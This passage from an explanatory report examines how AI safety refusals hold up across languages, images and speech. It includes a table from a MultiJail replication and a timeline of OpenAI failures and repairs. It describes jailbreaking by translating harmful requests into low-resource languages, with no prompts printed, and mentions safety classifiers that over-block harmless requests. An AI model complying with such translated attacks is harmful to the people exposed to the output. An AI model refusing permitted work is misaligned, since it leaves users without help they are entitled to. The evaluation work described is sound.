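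Test results also depend on whether the test covers the underlying model or the finished product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products released on November 9 are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The two products could therefore respond differently to the same request, even though the underlying model has learned the same things. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as a software agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production, and the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

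Classifiers let a developer respond quickly, but they often block too much at first. Anthropic temporarily gave Opus 5.5 a wider margin against cybersecurity jailbreaks while it worked on reducing false alarms. OpenAI took a similar approach in 2024, when it instructed the alpha version of GPT-4o's voice mode not to sing at all, as a precaution against reproducing copyrighted music. A developer may therefore block a failure well before its product handles harmless requests properly again.

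In its summary of Opus 5.5's harmlessness results, Anthropic compares models by subject and by length of conversation. Speakers of a particular language need a finer breakdown, and so do people who use pictures or speech. An average over several languages can hide a serious failure in one of them. Suppose that a developer tests seven languages, and the model responds safely to 99.8% of harmful requests in six of them but to only 94.2% in the seventh:

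(6 × 99.8% + 94.2%) ÷ 7 = 99.0%

The average looks excellent, yet the unsafe rate in the seventh language is 5.8%, 29 times the rate in the others. A language missing from the test does not affect the average, however badly the model does in it. Developers are most likely to have test material in widely used languages, where refusals also tend to hold best.

Outside evaluations before release do not always test refusals. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses what advanced models can do, tested Mythos 5.2 before its launch under an agreement that covered the model's ability to carry out AI research but not its refusals.

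### MultiJail on newer models

The best evidence on whether the language gap has closed comes from researchers outside the companies whose models showed it. Lee and colleagues, who ran the English-Korean experiment, also repeated MultiJail, the 2023 test of translated harmful requests, collecting 81,900 answers from 13 models in ten languages. On average, 24.5% of answers were unsafe in the three low-resource languages and 22.2% in the four high-resource ones, which this time included English.

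That is a gap of 2.3 points, but few of the models are close to the average.

| Model | Unsafe rate in low-resource languages minus rate in high-resource languages, in points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
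| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3 | −1.5 |

Llama 3.1, EXAONE 3.5 and Mistral Large 3 account for all of the average gap. The other ten models average −0.2 points, so as a group they were very slightly safer in the low-resource languages. The frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic are all within 1 point of zero. Lee and colleagues write that Google's are too, but their own list puts Gemini 3 Pro at +2.8.

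Llama 3.1, EXAONE 3.5 and Gemma 2 date from 2024, although Lee and colleagues describe all 13 models as releases from 2025 and 2026. These three are also the smallest models named in the table, so it is hard to say whether age or size explains the large gaps in Llama 3.1 and EXAONE 3.5. Gemma 2 had almost no gap, though it is as old as Llama 3.1 and nearly as small. Neither age nor size explains the gap in Mistral Large 3, a recent model with 675 billion parameters.

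The statistics need some care as well. Lee and colleagues report that the overall difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The number of answers suggests otherwise:

81,900 answers ÷ 13 models ÷ 10 languages = 630 answers for each model in each language

The seven high- and low-resource languages therefore supplied 13 × 7 × 630 = 57,330 answers. If all the answers were independent, a difference of 2.3 points would be more than six standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. The reported p-value of 0.24 would instead fit a sample of about 2,200. That is close to the number of requests times the number of languages (315 × 7 = 2,205), so the team may have combined the models' answers before running the test. Answers to the same request are not fully independent, so the larger count overstates the certainty. Even so, the reported p-value is weak evidence that the gap is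 zero.

The significance marks for single models are also odd. Lee and colleagues mark Mistral's 8.8-point gap as significant but not Llama 3.1's 17.4-point gap. With 630 answers per language, the larger gap would be more than ten standard errors, so the missing mark is probably a mistake.

### Equal rates can both be high

A gap close to zero means that a model is about as safe in one group of languages as in the other, but the model may still be unsafe in both. In the repeat of MultiJail, more than a fifth of the answers were unsafe even in the high-resource languages.

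These rates look much worse than GPT-4's on plain requests in 2023, but the two sets of figures may not measure the same thing. MultiJail has 315 requests, so 630 answers per language means each model answered every request twice. Lee and colleagues might have sent each plain request twice, or they might have followed the original study and sent it once alone and once with a jailbreak text, which would raise the unsafe rate considerably.

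If they did the latter, a fairer comparison would average GPT-4's two results from 2023, with English counted among the high-resource languages as in the repeat:

high-resource languages: (2.95% + 37.2%) ÷ 2 = 20.1%

low-resource languages: (10.2% + 44.8%) ÷ 2 = 27.5%

On that reading, the gap shrank from about 7 points for GPT-4 to about 2 for the average newer model, while the unsafe rate in high-resource languages barely changed. Even this comparison is rough, because the mix of models includes several small ones and the grading may have differed.

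The choice of requests also affects the gap. DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Llama 4 and Qwen3 were all slightly safer in MultiJail's low-resource languages. But all four had complied more often in Korean than in English when Lee and colleagues sent their own plain requests. Korean has far more training text than Swahili or Javanese, so a lack of text cannot explain that result. MultiJail has been public since 2023, and developers may have trained on its requests or similar ones. If they did, a small gap on MultiJail would overstate how well refusals hold on new requests.

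A model can also have a low unsafe rate because its answers are poor. Lee and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhang, Patel and colleagues, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, in which some leading models gave more harmful answers to requests in English than in lower-resource languages. The study attributes part of this reversal of the usual pattern to weaker models' limited ability in those languages.

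### Dates of failures and repairs

For most of these failures, the record narrows down when the repair could have happened but doesn't give an exact date. The table covers OpenAI's products, which have the longest public history across languages, images and speech. It lists early public reports of each failure, but there may have been earlier ones.

| Failure | Product launch | Early public report | Repair | Most recent figure |
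|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in low-resource languages | ChatGPT, November 2022; GPT-4, March 2023 | October 2023 | By April 2025 on MultiJail, judging by o4-mini | GPT-5.2: gap of −0.2 points (2026) |
| Harmful writing in pictures | GPT-4V, September 2023 | September 2023, in the system card | 100% refusal on one screenshot test by launch | GPT-5.4-mini: 26 points fewer refusals with pictures (2026) |
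| Plain harmful requests in speech | GPT-4o voice, limited alpha by August 2024 | August 2024, in the system card: 7% unsafe, against 5% in text | Mostly carried over from text training | GPT-realtime-2: 1.1% unsafe in five languages (2026) |
| Noisy or interrupted speech | As above | August 2024, in the system card | Unfinished in August 2024; later date unknown | Varied voices and background sounds changed refusals by less than 1 point in English (2026) |
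| Identifying a speaker by voice | As above | August 2024, in the system card | By August 2024 | 98% refused (2024) |
| Ignoring that the speaker is a child | As above | 2026 | Date unknown | GPT-4o-Audio: 0% of answers took account of it (2026) |

The shortest repair times were for failures that OpenAI found itself. It tested screenshots and speaker identification before launch, so the first public report of each failure came with a repair. These times look short partly because the company chose when to publish. Whether a gap counts as closed can also depend on the test, as the repair for text in images shows.

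The language gap took longer to close. Researchers published the failures of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in October 2023, and OpenAI released o4-mini, which shows no gap on the MultiJail test, in April 2025. OpenAI therefore closed the gap on that test within 18 months. It may have done so much sooner, because the repeated test included none of the models OpenAI released in between.

Users also had to move to a newer model to benefit. A company can retire an old model or put a new classifier in front of it on its own service, but it cannot do either for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, was slightly safer in MultiJail's low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones, though being far larger than Llama 3.1 8B may have helped. Anyone still running Llama 3.1 8B without fixing it themselves has the 17-point gap.
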